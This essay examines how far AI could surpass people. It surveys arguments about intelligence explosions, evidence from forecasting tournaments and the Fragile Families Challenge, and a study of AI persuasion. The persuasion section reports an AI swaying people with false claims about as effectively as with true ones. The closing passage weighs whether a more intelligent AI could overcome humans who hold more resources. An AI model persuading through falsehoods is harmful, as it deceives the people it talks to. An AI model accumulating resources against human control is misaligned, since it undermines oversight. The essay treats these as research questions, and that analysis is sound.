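In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord quotes this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

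Taken literally, Good's definition is impossible to meet, because no machine can play noughts and crosses far better than a person who already plays it perfectly. But his argument requires only that machine design has plenty of room for improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the problem by asking only that a superintelligence greatly exceed human performance in almost all areas of interest. He says it might think like a person but much faster, consist of many minds working together, or think better than people in the way that people think better than other animals. Both definitions compare machines with people, and neither requires a mind that knows everything.

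Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *That Alien Message*, and Nate Soares argue that the limits lie far above us. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the speed of computers and brains. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor steps in a row to do the work of one neural signal. At a billion steps per second, it would still think

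10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person, and would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes. It would not need sleep, and it could make copies of itself that share what they learn.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they argue in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* that nothing makes these likely to lie near the human level. They point out that human intelligence has many limitations, and people still went to the moon while chimpanzees did not.

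It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had taken people to the limit of what is possible in every task. This is a good argument about intelligence in general, but weak evidence about any particular task. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster still has to wait for a mouse to age, and a thousand copies of a mind with the same evidence have the same limit as one.

### Where improvement could stop

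Ord lists six limits that could end an intelligence explosion:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments, would lose some unbalanced games and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Resources may run out. Our solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching others would take a long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
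- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- The training data may lack the information that some skills require.
- The AI that starts the process may have limitations that stop it earlier.

The first of these six limits restricts what intelligence can achieve, while the other five restrict how much intelligence anyone can build. Ord warns that people discussing intelligence explosions sometimes assume progress would stop only at the first limit, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. He thinks progress could stop well below that level, and that different explosions might end at different levels.

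He also shows that a skill can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. A machine that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, compared with once in 1,000 at 99.9% and once in 10,000 at 99.99%. The percentage can never exceed 100, but the number of tasks between mistakes can grow without limit. Above 99%, the percentage has almost no room to rise, but the remaining improvement would matter a great deal to an airline choosing a system to land its planes.

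### Are people already close to the ceiling?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI can far surpass people in chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but that few real tasks are like chess. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people already perform close to that limit.

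*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The essay admits that these predictions need to be more precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human failings such as impatience. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

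Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. For each field, he asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else is scarce. Experiments on living cells take time, some questions lack data, some systems are chaotic, and laws or customs can keep people from using good ideas. He thinks intelligence can eventually get around many of these obstacles, for example through better instruments. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

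Amodei can therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that better thinking sometimes adds little. They predict a lasting limit in two areas, whereas he expects most bottlenecks to ease as people and machines collect the data they lack.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge is an example of a prediction task in which better methods hardly helped. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran it in 2017 and published the results in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, and gave competing teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth year. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted.

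Salganik and colleagues scored each of the 160 teams by

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple statistical model did almost as well with just four pieces of information, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing when the child was nine. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the prediction method.

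To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published a follow-up in 2024. They divided the error into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best possible method of predicting outcomes from the recorded information. Learning error is the additional error that comes from not having found that method. The interviews revealed important events after the child turned nine and facts about family life that no survey question had covered, and both add to the irreducible error. There was probably a lot of learning error too, because about 2,000 families are too few to show how thousands of variables combine.

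A more intelligent forecaster could reduce the learning error, perhaps by using what she knew about other families. She would need more data to reduce the irreducible error, but that data might exist. Someone who talked to each family every month would know about many events the survey missed. So the challenge fits Amodei's view that data can be scarcer than intelligence. It gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it does not show that the outcomes themselves are random. The teams used 2017 methods, so their scores do not show how well current AI systems would do with the same data.

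### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction more directly. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such tournaments, reported in February that people still forecast better than AI. It projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 AI systems forecast the answers to 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared the team with the ten best AI systems. The professionals won, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they had won every such comparison so far.

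In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a closer result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with the best records in past forecasting tournaments, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing comparison of forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters have not taken part since 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound.

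ForecastBench also includes questions that people bet on in prediction markets. It shows forecasters the market price, which reflects how likely the bettors think an event is. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than someone who copied the price. After allowing for luck across so many tests, none had clearly done better.

On 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Entrants could update their forecasts, and those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.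 Hindustan Times adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and that the cup covers only about four months.

The same article reports that one of the developers of an AI forecaster called Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This doesn't prove skill. It amounts to doubling the money almost 16 times, and if a million people each bet everything they had on each of 16 tosses of a fair coin, about 15 would win every time. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use such markets, so a few spectacular winners would appear even if nobody had any skill.

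These results suggest that AI is now about as good as skilled people at short-range forecasts. They do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams. AI and people may be about equal because both are near the limit of possible accuracy, or because AI is passing the human level as it continues to improve. If AI forecasts stay at about this level for years, that will support the first explanation.

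Some evidence supports the second. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, points to flaws that developers could fix, such as an inability to read some web pages. It also reports that an AI can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. Few human forecasters would do this, so human forecasters can't have been at the ceiling for that question.

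The maximum accuracy of political forecasts may still be lower than that of weather forecasts. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, whereas governments react to one another's moves. For example, a forecast of a surprise attack may lead the target to prepare and the attacker to call it off.

AI systems have also done worse on questions that depend more on understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on the conditional ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters.

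A correct answer to a conditional question may not show what causes what, just as the survey of coffee and sleep could not. Voters may choose one party when the economy is already weak, and that alone could make a crash more likely after that party wins. A system could forecast elections and crashes better than anyone without understanding how one affects the other.

### Persuasion

The strongest evidence about persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and rated the position again.

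The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The table shows how many more points, on average, the AI moved people's opinions than the humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
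| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with the debaters within each experiment and found that the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

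The AI normally replied within a second, in messages of about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

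In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of these effects did not last. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

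The study does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction as they worded it, because changing an opinion about policy doesn't require people to act against their own interests, and they had already argued that donating a small bonus to charity doesn't really either. But the study is strong evidence against their broader view that people are close to the limit in persuasion. Trained debaters with money at stake fell far short of the best possible result in a written conversation. At human speed, the AI and the coached debaters did equally well, and both may have been near the limit for short, slow messages. The limit was clearly higher without those restrictions on length and speed.

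The AI also didn't need a deeper understanding of people to win. Its advantage seems to have come from writing more and writing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas, but here it apparently accounted for the AI's whole advantage. The result might be different in a conversation in person or with a trusted friend.

### Why a small edge can be enough

Even a low ceiling can leave room for a decisive advantage. Suppose a series of bets pays even money, most people guess right half the time, and nobody with the available evidence can be right more than 52% of the time. The headroom is only two percentage points. Someone who reaches the ceiling can expect to win 520 of 1,000 bets, with a typical deviation of

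√(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8.

She is ahead if she wins at least 501 bets, and the chance of that is about 0.9. Her advantage grows with the number of bets.

| Number of bets | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If she stakes 4% of her money on each bet, she will typically double it about every 870 bets and have around 3,000 times her starting amount after 10,000 bets. That would take 27 years at one bet a day, but only ten days for a machine that could find and place 1,000 such bets a day. The speed and copying that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would matter most in cases like this, even if no amount of thinking could raise the 52%.

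The calculation assumes that the bets are independent and that somebody keeps accepting them. If all 1,000 bets depended on the result of one election, her chance of being ahead would still be 52%. In a market, other people would notice that she kept winning, and the odds would move against her.

Kaj Sotala makes a related argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), in reply to the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Lawrence holds that uncertainty grows so quickly as people look ahead that more computing power eventually stops helping, and that this limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them, because the size of the human brain depends on things like the width of the birth canal and the supply of food, not on how predictable the world is.

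Sotala uses superforecasters as evidence that it was possible to do better than ordinary human performance. In a large tournament that began in 2011, they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. In the first year they scored 0.25 and the other participants scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" to everything gives 0.5. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably did not consider far more factors than everyone else. He suggests that a modest increase in how much a mind can consider at once might improve its forecasts a lot. People usually imagine future events with about three causes and six steps, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, while a machine could handle thousands.

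This shows that ordinary forecasters were well below the ceiling, but not that superforecasters were. Sotala also thinks a superintelligence could outperform people by learning and adapting faster, which, like steering a chaotic system, doesn't depend on long forecasts. A chess master, for example, wins by responding better than her opponent to each new position, without working out the whole game before her first move.

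An advantage in skill can be too small to make up for a bad starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero's chess rating is about 3,500, that a grandmaster's is about 2,500, and that starting without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points. At 1,500, it would score about one point in 300 games against the grandmaster. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because programs since trained to play without a queen have beaten many strong players in fast games. But no program could win with only its king left. People who start a conflict with far more resources might likewise hold off a more intelligent opponent, at least until it had time to acquire resources of its own.
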